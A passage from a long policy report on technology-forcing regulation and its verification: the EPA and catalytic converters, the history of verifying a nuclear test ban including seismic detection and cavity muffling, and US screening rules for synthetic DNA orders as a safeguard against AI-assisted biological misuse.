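He postponed the full limits for a year and set interim ones that he expected most cars to meet without a converter. He set stricter limits for California, which bought about a tenth of new cars, so that every manufacturer would have to gain experience with converters there. California had long regulated exhaust ahead of the federal government. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* argues that accounts of the converter underrate the state's role.

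The manufacturers were right that they could not reliably build a full range of cars to the 1975 limits on time, but their claims about how often converters failed were weaker. Chrysler had reported failure rates of up to 40%, but its test routine was deliberately harsh, and some of the catalysts that companies counted as failures still worked. One that had partly melted removed 70% of hydrocarbons and 90% of carbon monoxide.

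### What the EPA could threaten

Fines and a refusal to certify cars for sale were severe penalties, but the threat to use them was weak because about one American job in seven depended on car production. Leventhal wrote that the EPA would undoubtedly never use its power to shut the industry down, and Muskie himself had told the Senate that Congress would step in first.

Chrysler spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as GM or Ford, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. In September 1972 it chose Universal Oil Products over Engelhard as its catalyst supplier, saving about $5 a car. Engelhard's catalysts had the best test record, and Chrysler had never tried Universal's honeycomb catalyst in a car. Engelhard's representatives testified that Chrysler had also held their company's outspoken evidence to the EPA against it. Ruckelshaus had "serious reservations"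 about Chrysler's good faith but gave it the extension. Refusing might have closed the company in 1975 and put many blameless employees out of work.

*Implementing technology-forcing policies*, a 2005 study of the Act by the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave, suggests that Chrysler may have held back on research because it did not believe regulators would enforce the law (cited in Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2008, as quoted in *Regulator credibility*). GM and Ford invested heavily, so the same threat worked on them but perhaps not on Chrysler, which was smaller and had less money to spend.

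The EPA also depended on the companies for information. Ruckelshaus complained in 1972 that they often submitted test results without saying what equipment the car carried or why they had run the test. The settlement of the 1969 lawsuit worsened the shortage by forbidding carmakers to share research on emission controls, and Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the result as an "information vacuum." The EPA's hearings helped fill it because the agency could subpoena documents and question suppliers, who wanted to sell converters and had less reason than carmakers did to call them unworkable.

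### Honda's engine

The evidence most awkward for Detroit came from a competitor, Honda. Its CVCC engine ignites a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture, which then lights a much leaner mixture in the main cylinder. The fuel burns more completely, so less pollution reaches the exhaust. Every Honda that the EPA tested easily met the original 1975 limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide without a converter. Honda also reported success with a modified Chevrolet Vega, a small GM car. Toyo Kogyo, the Japanese maker of Mazdas, met the limits with a rotary engine, though with a 15% to 17% loss in fuel economy.

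American companies could no longer call the limits impossible, but they could still argue that the deadline was too soon. The EPA estimated that other makers would need well over five years to convert their factories to Honda's system, and Ford expected the full changeover to take a decade. Tests on large cars had barely begun. Ruckelshaus thought large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have met the limits if the companies had started work on other engines early in 1971, although he admitted this was hindsight.

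### From 1975 to the original limits

Converters spread faster than Ruckelshaus had required. The National Academies report that 81% of new cars in model year 1975 had an oxidising catalyst, although he had expected most cars outside California to do without one. Fuel prices were part of the reason. Buyers wanted economical cars after the 1973 oil embargo, and as Chen and colleagues explain, an engine without a converter could meet the interim limits only by burning more fuel. This demand could speed the spread of converters only because the companies had already committed money to factories to meet the law.

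The full limits took much longer. An article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1975) reports that in March 1975 the EPA was considering another one-year suspension, this time of the 1977 limits. In 1977 Congress postponed the deadlines and loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides.

| Model year | Hydrocarbons (g/mile) | Carbon monoxide (g/mile) | Nitrogen oxides (g/mile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any controls | 8.7 | 90 | 3.4 |
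| 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1977 | 1.5 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 1994 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

The original hydrocarbon limit came into force five years late and the carbon monoxide limit six years late, with waivers for about a third of petrol cars in 1981 and 1982. The nitrogen oxides limit was 18 years late.

The timing of the 1981 step suggests that the law was driving the technology. Three-way catalysts or fuel injection were on under 5% of new cars in 1980 and on 69% in 1981, when the limit on nitrogen oxides halved. The industry had offered the 1980 date in 1969, before the Act, but nobody could have enforced that promise, and in 1975 the interim limits had already cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 83% from uncontrolled levels.

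Retrospective studies estimate that emission controls on a 1981 car cost roughly $875 to $1,350 in 2002 dollars. The EPA later compared forecasts with actual costs and found that its own were within 20%, while the manufacturers' ranged from 50% too low to 140% too high. The agency was evaluating its own forecasts, but the manufacturers' errors in both directions suggest that the companies were sometimes guessing as well as exaggerating.

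### Why forcing worked only in part

*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares the catalytic converter with the airbag and concludes that the airbag took so much longer because of politics and the regulatory process, not cost and complexity. *Innovation and Technology Policy* (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007) summarises the main point, which is that the airbag regulator could delay its own rule, whereas the EPA needed an act of Congress. The EPA could grant one year by itself, but for any longer delay carmakers had to persuade Congress in public, which is harder than persuading a new transportation secretary. Congress granted a further delay in 1977, so writing the deadline into law made delay harder but did not rule it out.

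Lee and colleagues object that this account treats the technology as a black box. A working prototype needs further development before dozens of suppliers can build the system together, and airbags and converters may have differed in how much they needed. In *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (2007), the same researchers used patent applications from 1970 to 1998 to study the law's effect on invention. They found that the exhaust rules stimulated innovation and that American firms became more inventive relative to foreign ones. Patents are a better measure of invention than of clean air, but the finding fits the timing of the catalysts.

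Before 1970, the main obstacle to cleaner exhaust was probably a lack of political will, since a converter existed but no law gave carmakers a reason to perfect it. Once Congress had acted, the main obstacle was the time needed to make millions of durable converters. Lee and colleagues argue that a regulator who wants to force a technology must know enough about it, and about the industry's capacity to innovate, to set the right standard. A regulator who misjudges either may have to back down, as California did in 1996 when it dropped its first quotas for zero-emission cars. Congress had more reason to be confident about hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, which a device already used on forklifts could remove, than about nitrogen oxides, which also required electronics that carmakers had not yet developed.

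## Verifying a ban on nuclear tests, 1958 to 2026

Countries negotiating a ban on nuclear tests spent years arguing about verification, which means checking that a party keeps a rule without relying on its word. They argued because, while a regulator can order a carmaker to hand over a car for testing, a government that suspects a rival of secretly testing a nuclear weapon may have to find out from thousands of kilometres away. Rival states that agreed to limit AI development would face a similar problem.

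### How to detect a distant explosion

An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth. The fastest, called P-waves, squeeze and stretch the rock as they pass, much as sound does to air. Analysts work out where and how deep the waves started by comparing when they reach different stations. They then have to rule out earthquakes, and seismologists record more than 600 of those a day. Many earthquakes start too deep for anyone to have put a bomb there. For shallow ones, analysts compare the P-waves with the waves that travel along the Earth's surface. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that surface waves from earthquakes are on average more than six times as large as those from explosions with equally strong P-waves.

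Three other kinds of station help detect tests. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and for xenon, a gas that is hard to contain underground because it barely reacts with anything. Their samples can show that a blast was nuclear, which seismic waves alone cannot. Infrasound stations detect explosions in the atmosphere from sound too low for people to hear. Hydroacoustic stations pick up sound travelling through a deep layer of the ocean that carries it very well. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the international network can detect an underwater explosion equal to less than a ton of TNT in most of the world's oceans.

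Underground tests are the hardest to detect, especially if someone muffles them. The Council gives this formula for the former Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan, where m is the seismic magnitude and Y is the bomb's yield in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT):

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

For a 1-kiloton bomb the logarithm is zero, so the magnitude is 4.45. Now suppose the bomb goes off in an air-filled cavity 50 metres across, about a kilometre down in a salt deposit. Most of the energy goes into raising the pressure in the cavity instead of crushing rock, and the seismic waves may be 70 times smaller. Each unit of magnitude stands for a tenfold change in the size of the waves, so dividing by 70 lowers the magnitude by log₁₀ 70, or 1.85, to 2.6. An unmuffled bomb of about 15 tons would give the same reading. (The 0.75 in the formula reflects the practice of burying bigger bombs deeper,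 and for very small ones the Council uses 1 instead.)

In 2007 the main seismic stations of the international network had a 90% chance of detecting an event of magnitude 3.4 in Asia, Europe or North Africa. They would almost certainly have detected the unmuffled bomb and could easily have missed the muffled one, although stations closer to the source can record smaller events. The muffled bomb could also be confused with more natural events, since roughly 500 seismic events a day worldwide exceed magnitude 2.6, compared with roughly seven above 4.45.

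### The Conference of Experts and the new data, 1958 to 1959

Public pressure for a ban came from fear of fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. The United States wanted to agree on how to monitor a ban before committing to one, because it thought the closed Soviet society could hide tests. The Soviet Union wanted the ban first and suspected that inspectors would be spies. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists first work out whether monitoring was possible. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that the question was political, but eventually agreed.

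Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958. Their only data on underground explosions came from Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American test. The size of the monitoring network depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify. American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events as large as a 1-kiloton explosion would take 650 stations, while the Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships, which the delegates expected to identify 90% of events equal to 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to check the rest, between 20 and 100 a year.

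The delegates agreed that such a system was technically feasible but disagreed about who could order an inspection. The West wanted an inspection after every suspicious event, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto.

Formal negotiations opened that October, and the three nuclear powers soon stopped testing. Just before stopping, the United States carried out several more underground explosions in a series called Hardtack II. In January 1959 American diplomats presented the results, which made a ban look harder to verify. The seismic signals seemed weaker for a given yield than Rainier had suggested, so many more earthquakes would look like explosions. The United States now thought the Geneva network could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might be mistaken for a 5-kiloton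 explosion. James Fisk, who had led the American experts, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

The muffling theory appeared at about the same time, when physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large cavity could make its seismic signal 300 times smaller. A bomb 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima might then escape detection, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. Edward Teller, a physicist who opposed a ban, had suggested that RAND study the idea, so the Soviet side had some reason to be suspicious. But Hans Bethe, another physicist, who supported a ban, also thought the theory was right and helped present it to the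 Soviet scientists.

At a second technical meeting in late 1959, American and Soviet scientists interpreted the same measurements differently. For the seismic magnitude m of an explosion of Y kilotons, the Americans got m = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviets left out readings they considered unreliable and got m = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. A 1-kiloton bomb would have a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. Because small earthquakes are so common, this difference greatly changed the estimated number of earthquakes above the magnitude of such a bomb. The Americans expected 25,000 a year and the Soviets 3,000. Barth found no evidence in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had instructed its scientists to disagree.

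Each side was partly right. The Council's formula for Nevada gives a 1-kiloton bomb a magnitude of 4.05, closer to the Soviet figure. The Americans were right that muffling works, whereas one Soviet scientist had suggested that a cavity might even strengthen the signal. But the only nuclear test known to have come close to full muffling, an American one of 0.38 kilotons in 1966, weakened the signal by a factor of about 70, far less than 300.

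### Twenty inspections or three, 1960 to 1963

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only underground tests above magnitude 4.75. It also wanted to inspect 30% of unidentified seismic events, which it expected to mean about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. Moscow accepted the magnitude limit but refused the quota, and later offered three inspections. Both countries resumed testing in 1961.

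The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments more willing to compromise. President Kennedy lowered the US demand to 8 to 10 inspections a year, and Khrushchev offered two or three. They also discussed sealed automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil. The United States thought seven might be enough, and the Soviets would accept three.

By then the technical case for many inspections was weaker. American researchers had found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not the 100 they had believed. They expected only 10 to 15 events a year of that size to remain unidentified, and 30% of that is three to five, close to the Soviet offer. But the United States had dropped the magnitude limit, so the ban would also cover smaller explosions, which are harder to tell from the far more numerous small earthquakes. Monitoring from outside the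 Soviet Union was also improving. The State Department's 1962 *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* gave magnitude 4.75 as roughly the smallest Soviet event that Western stations could detect and 4.2 as a reasonable goal for 1965.

Richards and Zavales think a complete ban would have lacked the votes in Congress even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, had opposed a ban during Eisenhower's presidency. Because verification and political support were both in doubt, it is hard to say that either one alone prevented a complete ban.

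In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive debris and sound from explosions in air or water can travel far beyond a country's borders, so each government could watch for them with its own equipment. The treaty therefore needed no inspections, and its text does not mention verification. Underground tests, the subject of the dispute, remained legal as long as their debris stayed inside the country.

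This reasoning applied less well to space. A Pentagon panel warned in 1962 that tests there would be difficult to detect, but the governments banned them anyway. They may have been more willing to accept imperfect verification for tests they had less use for. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, but only after the Joint Chiefs of Staff made an extensive underground test programme a condition of their support. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

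### From a technical gap to an argument, 1963 to 1999

Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. They did so without the Geneva network, which would have performed about ten times better. By the early 1970s it was clear that almost no earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China looked like a 5-kiloton explosion, whereas Romney had expected 100 to 500 such earthquakes a year. Much of the improvement came from comparing P-waves with surface waves, a method developed too late for the negotiations. The failed talks had helped increase funding for this research. Barth reports that the Defense Department's concern with detecting tests raised government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s.

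From 1958 until the late 1960s, governments lacked some of the technology needed to verify a ban on explosions above a few kilotons, although American experts overstated the problem. After that, governments cited verification mainly to justify a choice they had made because they wanted to keep developing weapons, though the objection still had some merit for small or muffled tests. Diplomats briefly returned to the idea of a complete ban in the late 1970s, but serious negotiations began only in 1994, after the Cold War.

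Those negotiations produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The Geneva conference worked by consensus and could not reach it, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996, as recounted in *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, a doctors' movement against nuclear weapons. The treaty takes effect only when all 44 named states with nuclear technology have ratified it. The United States signed in 1996, but the Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Approval required a two-thirds majority.

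In 1999, a senator could reasonably have wanted to wait for better evidence that a test ban could be verified and that American warheads could be maintained without testing. A year after the vote, only three stations of the planned international monitoring network had been certified, although the United States had its own system of satellites, aircraft and seismometers. The American maintenance programme was also in its early stages. Better evidence on both points is now available, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

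### What the monitoring network can detect

*Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (National Academy of Sciences, 2002) points out that a cheater has to keep every kind of signal low at once. It also concluded that the finished network would detect and identify any explosion of at least 1 kiloton if nobody tried to hide it. In 2012 the National Research Council found that the network's seismic stations could already detect unmuffled explosions well below 1 kiloton anywhere in the world.

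The CTBTO, the Vienna organisation preparing to verify the treaty, runs the network. It has nearly 300 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year (CTBTO, 2026). Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the following numbers of stations.

| Type of station | Planned | Certified by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 |
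| Infrasound | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 |
| Total | 321 | 293 |

Some of the equipment is past its design life, and member states have frozen the budget for 2026 and 2027. The network nevertheless detected all six of the nuclear tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which had a yield of less than a kiloton and took place when the network was still incomplete. But North Korea announced these tests and apparently made no attempt to muffle them, so the detections show that monitoring works at scale, but not how well it would detect tests by a state determined to hide them.

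The best evidence for this is the practical difficulty of muffling a nuclear test. A 1-kiloton bomb needs a cavity of about 65,000 cubic metres. The cheapest way to make one is to dissolve it out of salt, which takes about seven times that volume of fresh water, enough to fill some 180 Olympic swimming pools. The builders then have to get rid of the brine without anyone noticing. North Korea has no known salt deposits, and cavities in hard rock cost more and are more likely to leak xenon.

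Even an experienced state has had trouble muffling a larger bomb. In 1976 the Soviet Union set off a bomb of 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity left by an earlier explosion. The cavity was too small for that yield, so it reduced the seismic signal only by a factor of 12 to 15, and stations as far away as Canada recorded the test.

The 2012 National Academies study also estimated that a country wanting no more than a 10% chance of detection in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to keep its test below 1 kiloton, even with full muffling. This is consistent with the worked example above, because the network may detect many events that are too small for it to detect 90% of the time. The subcommittee that examined evasion called muffled tests of 1 to 10 kilotons "not credible" for the countries that most concerned the United States, but acknowledged that specialists still held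 strong views on both sides.

### What opponents still have on their side

Very small tests remain hard to detect. In a hydronuclear test, the nuclear reaction releases less energy than the conventional explosive that sets it off. The treaty bans such tests, but even special monitoring at a known test site can detect explosions only down to about 5 tons. If Russia or China ran tests below that level while the United States obeyed the ban, the United States would be at a disadvantage and might never know. The National Research Council judged that hydronuclear tests would have limited value for maintaining American weapons, but another country might benefit more from them.

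Opponents also worry that the American arsenal will become less reliable as warheads age. Without test explosions, engineers have to rely on computer models, inspections of stored warheads, and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The Council concluded that the United States could keep its weapons safe and reliable with these methods for the foreseeable future if it paid for the work. It also found that most production facilities were old, and that recent inspections had not supplied the data that future assessments would need. Opponents can fairly reply that Congress decides on the funding every year, even though the treaty is permanent.

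In *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, Robinson, Foster and Scheber (2012) challenged the Council's report at an event held by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Robinson and Foster had both run nuclear weapons laboratories, and Foster had urged the Senate to reject the 1963 treaty as well.

A ban is also strategically attractive to the United States. In 1958 a panel led by Bethe argued that further testing by both sides would quickly erode the American lead. The Council's 2012 findings support a similar conclusion, since countries can modify their weapons without testing if they stay within the range of designs they have already tested, which favours those with the most test data.

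### The treaty in 2026

By July 2026, 188 countries had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, but it still lacked ratification from nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can take effect. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. The Russian authorities still blame the United States for the treaty's failure to take effect, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Moscow newspaper Kommersant.

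Any one of the nine can keep the treaty from taking effect, so American ratification would not be enough, although it might persuade others. Most states have behaved as if the ban were in force. The CTBTO counts ten occasions of testing since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades. Only North Korea has tested in this century.

That restraint now looks less secure. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both countries deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The monitoring network would almost certainly have detected ordinary tests of a kiloton or more, so if the accusation is true, the explosions were probably very small or muffled. On-site inspectors would have a good chance of finding evidence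 of a test above 0.1 kilotons if they knew where to look and nobody obstructed them. But the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and the United States, Russia and China are among the states preventing that.

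## Screening orders for synthetic DNA, 2010 to 2026

Biologists routinely buy DNA online. They send a supplier a sequence of letters, one for each chemical unit (nucleotide) in a strand, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and study genes, but someone could also use it to make a dangerous virus, so many suppliers screen their orders. The leading suppliers have asked the US government to make screening compulsory, whereas carmakers fought the rules written for them and the nuclear powers could not agree on inspections. Congress still has not made DNA screening compulsory.

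### What screening involves and what it costs

Software compares each order with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, an expert examines the order and the supplier asks the customer what it is for. The supplier also verifies customers' identities and checks that they have a legitimate use for the material. It can refuse a suspicious order or report it to the FBI, and it keeps records that might help investigators. Screening reduces the risk of misuse but cannot remove it, because no check catches every dangerous order and there are other ways to obtain a pathogen.

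Most of the cost of screening is staff time. Two non-profit projects provide free screening software, but an expert still has to resolve each false alarm. If one order in a hundred takes an hour of an expert's time at $100 an hour, that adds an average of $1 per order, which is 1% of the price of a $100 order and 10% of a $10 one. Synthetic DNA has become much cheaper but experts' time has not, so screening takes up a growing share of what customers pay. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), a history by researchers at RAND, reports that suppliers and others made this complaint when the government consulted them in 2020. These respondents also said that one of the best ways to cut the cost would be for the government to provide an annotated database of dangerous sequences.

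Competition also puts pressure on companies to screen less thoroughly. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automatic check that would have been faster and cheaper than having experts review the results. Critics objected that it was less thorough than what many firms already did, and the two companies dropped it within months.

### Why AI policy includes a rule about DNA

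An AI model might help someone plan a biological attack, but the plan is harmless until somebody makes the physical material. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) therefore treats synthesis as the main point at which to stop misuse. Mehta and Hopkins both work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which campaigns for mandatory screening. Screening by the supplier also appeals to AI companies and regulators because it works whichever model the customer used, including one that anybody can download and modify.

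In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed officials to set up a screening framework. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in 2024 and presented it as a way to manage the risks of AI. President Trump cancelled Biden's order, but his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept screening as a priority.

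People disagree about how much AI has already raised the danger. AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialities. Sceptics have long argued that biology depends on practical skill that nobody can learn from written instructions. But the case for screening is older than modern AI and does not depend on which side is right.

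### Thirteen years of voluntary guidance

In 2002 scientists in New York State showed that they could make live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a supplier send a short, harmless piece of the smallpox genome to a house in London. That December a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended common, compulsory screening standards and a rule that federal grantees buy only from suppliers that met them. The government took almost 18 years to adopt the rule for grantees.

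Officials chose voluntary guidance instead. They argued that guidance would be easier to update than a law as the science changed and would not require a new regulatory apparatus. The Department of Health and Human Services issued it in October 2010. By then several companies were already screening orders, and two industry groups had published their own standards.

The department declined requests to widen the list beyond pathogens and toxins already under legal controls, because it saw no objective way to decide which other sequences were dangerous. The objection was technically sound, since a National Academies study had found that year that nobody could reliably predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. It was a reason to keep the list short, but screening against a short list could still have been compulsory. Screening for the pathogens already on the list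 had reached the second grade of feasibility by about 2010, since companies were doing it commercially and paying for it themselves.

A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that most suppliers followed the guidance. It also noted that federal grantees and contractors made up a very large share of American buyers, so a condition on their funding would give suppliers a strong incentive to comply. The government began reviewing the guidance in 2018, let the review lapse, restarted it in 2020 and published revised guidance, still voluntary, in October 2023.

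### The 2024 framework and the gap that followed

The framework that OSTP released in April 2024 would have been the first binding federal requirement. Anyone with federal money for life sciences research would have had to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that declared they met its standards. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first stage was due to start on 26 April 2025 and a stricter one in October 2026.

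Nobody had a method for checking the suppliers' declarations. Biden's order had asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to write specifications, and the Department of Homeland Security to develop tests. Neither had finished when Trump cancelled the order in January 2025.

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to start, Trump signed an order telling officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He asked for stronger enforcement and, by November 2025, a strategy for extending screening to research without federal funding. But in practice the order removed the existing safeguard before a replacement was ready. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. In the meantime, some researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they were unsure which rules applied to them.

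Technical limits do not explain the delay. In June 2025, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025) compiled proposals from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a partnership of universities and companies. The consortium thought the government could require suppliers to pass an outside assessment of their basic screening by 1 January 2026. The White House was not waiting for better standards either, because the policy it finally issued leaves NIST to write them.

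It is harder to say whether officials lacked will or capacity. Mehta and Hopkins report that cuts to staff and budgets had stalled biosecurity work at the health department, which suggests a capacity problem. But the president had given the job to OSTP, a White House office. It missed the 90-day deadline by more than a year, probably because it put other work first.

### What NSTM-6 requires

The new policy's full name is the 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives the main provisions. NTI is a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats and has promoted screening for years.

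Like the 2024 framework, NSTM-6 applies to people and institutions with federal life sciences funding. They may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software or a service that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences, which suppliers had been requesting for years, and will test screeners and suppliers.

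| | 2010 guidance | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | Nobody | Federally funded buyers | Federally funded buyers |
| Shortest dangerous sequence that screening should catch | 200 nucleotides | 200, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Who vouches for the supplier | Nobody | The supplier | NIST, after testing |
| Benchtop machines | Not covered | Checks at the point of sale | Checks at sale and on each job |
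| How long suppliers keep records | 8 years | 3 years | 8 years |

Benchtop machines let a laboratory make its own DNA, so there is no outside supplier to check the order. Under NSTM-6, a new machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use under conditions NIST has verified.

The penalties are heavy for a funding rule. An institution that breaks the conditions can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. It may also face a claim under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the federal government. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives universities a reason to supervise what their laboratories buy.

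The policy comes into force in stages over 340 days and applies in full from October 2027, about two and a half years after the 2024 framework was due to start. Whether it works will depend largely on NIST, whose duties are subject to available funding. The White House did not provide enough, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage by the journal *Science*. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects a large extra workload for biosafety officers at research institutions. The rule was issued despite a shortage of staff, which could easily prevent its enforcement.

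### Whom it leaves out

Private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal research money can still buy from any supplier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The estimate covers only research, and a person planning an attack would presumably have no federal funding either. The policy protects against such a person only if suppliers screen all their customers.

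Many suppliers that have to screen their university orders will screen all their orders, since that may be simpler. But a supplier that sells only to private customers has no such reason to screen, and it can undercut competitors that pay for screening. NSTM-6 is supposed to encourage screening of all orders, but NTI points out that it contains no mechanism for doing so.

Machines already in laboratories are also exempt. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins but does not require it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who pointed out this gap, also thinks screening is only one measure among many. She thinks the government should spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

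A future president could also undo the policy, as Trump undid the 2024 framework about a year after its release. Only a statute could cover every supplier and outlast a change of administration.

### An industry that wants the rule

For the most part, DNA suppliers are not resisting a screening mandate, which suggests that lobbying by the firms that would bear the cost is not the obstacle here.

DNA synthesis companies have supported regulation since at least 2006, when seven of them formed a consortium, partly to improve security and partly to lobby for clear rules before anything went wrong. They feared badly written rules like the law Congress passed in 2004. It made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years, but defined the virus so loosely that the ban arguably covered the harmless relative used in the vaccine. More recently, two large biotechnology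 companies, Twist and Ginkgo, have endorsed bills to require screening.

Self-interest explains much of the support for a mandate among firms that already screen. They would pay little more under one, while their cheaper rivals would have to start paying for screening. They also know that a single attack using purchased DNA could ruin the whole market. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, a commentary from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argues for a mandate on commercial grounds, because suppliers that refused to comply would lose access to the world's largest market. Mehta and Hopkins warn that the same incentives might lead large companies, which can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, to use the rules to keep newcomers out.

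Industry support has had exceptions. A 2021 Maryland bill would have required suppliers to obtain certification or pay up to $1,000 a day. The Maryland Tech Council, a trade group, opposed it, arguing that the matter called for federal regulation rather than a patchwork of state laws. The bill died before a floor vote. The council's argument about who should regulate is reasonable, but it leads to no regulation as long as Congress does nothing. Firms that do not screen have the most to lose from a mandate and little reason to publicize their views.

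On 3 June 2026 the suppliers gained support from an open letter organised by two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation. The trade magazine GEN published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories asked Congress to make screening compulsory before the end of its session and to require records of every order, so that investigators could trace a threat that had passed the initial check. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), as well as biologists, former White House officials and critics of the AI industry. They conceded that the evidence on AI's current contribution to biological threats was "genuinely mixed" and based their case on how fast AI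 was improving.

The suppliers' support is stronger evidence against the lobbying explanation than the AI executives' signatures, because the suppliers would be accepting a duty themselves. A screening mandate would cost OpenAI and Anthropic almost nothing, and it would put part of the burden of preventing AI-assisted attacks on another industry.

### Two bills and no vote

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require every company selling synthetic DNA or benchtop DNA synthesizers in the United States to screen orders and verify customers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) welcomed the bill and noted that many leading American firms already met its standards. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.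 The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists one co-sponsor and no action after the bill's introduction.

The House counterpart, H.R. 10197, came seven months later. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as introduced on 31 August and referred to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. That left about four months before the end of the Congress, when all unfinished bills lapse. By mid-November NTI was urging the sponsors to merge the two bills and aim to pass the combined bill early in the next Congress, with binding rules from the Commerce Department a year later.

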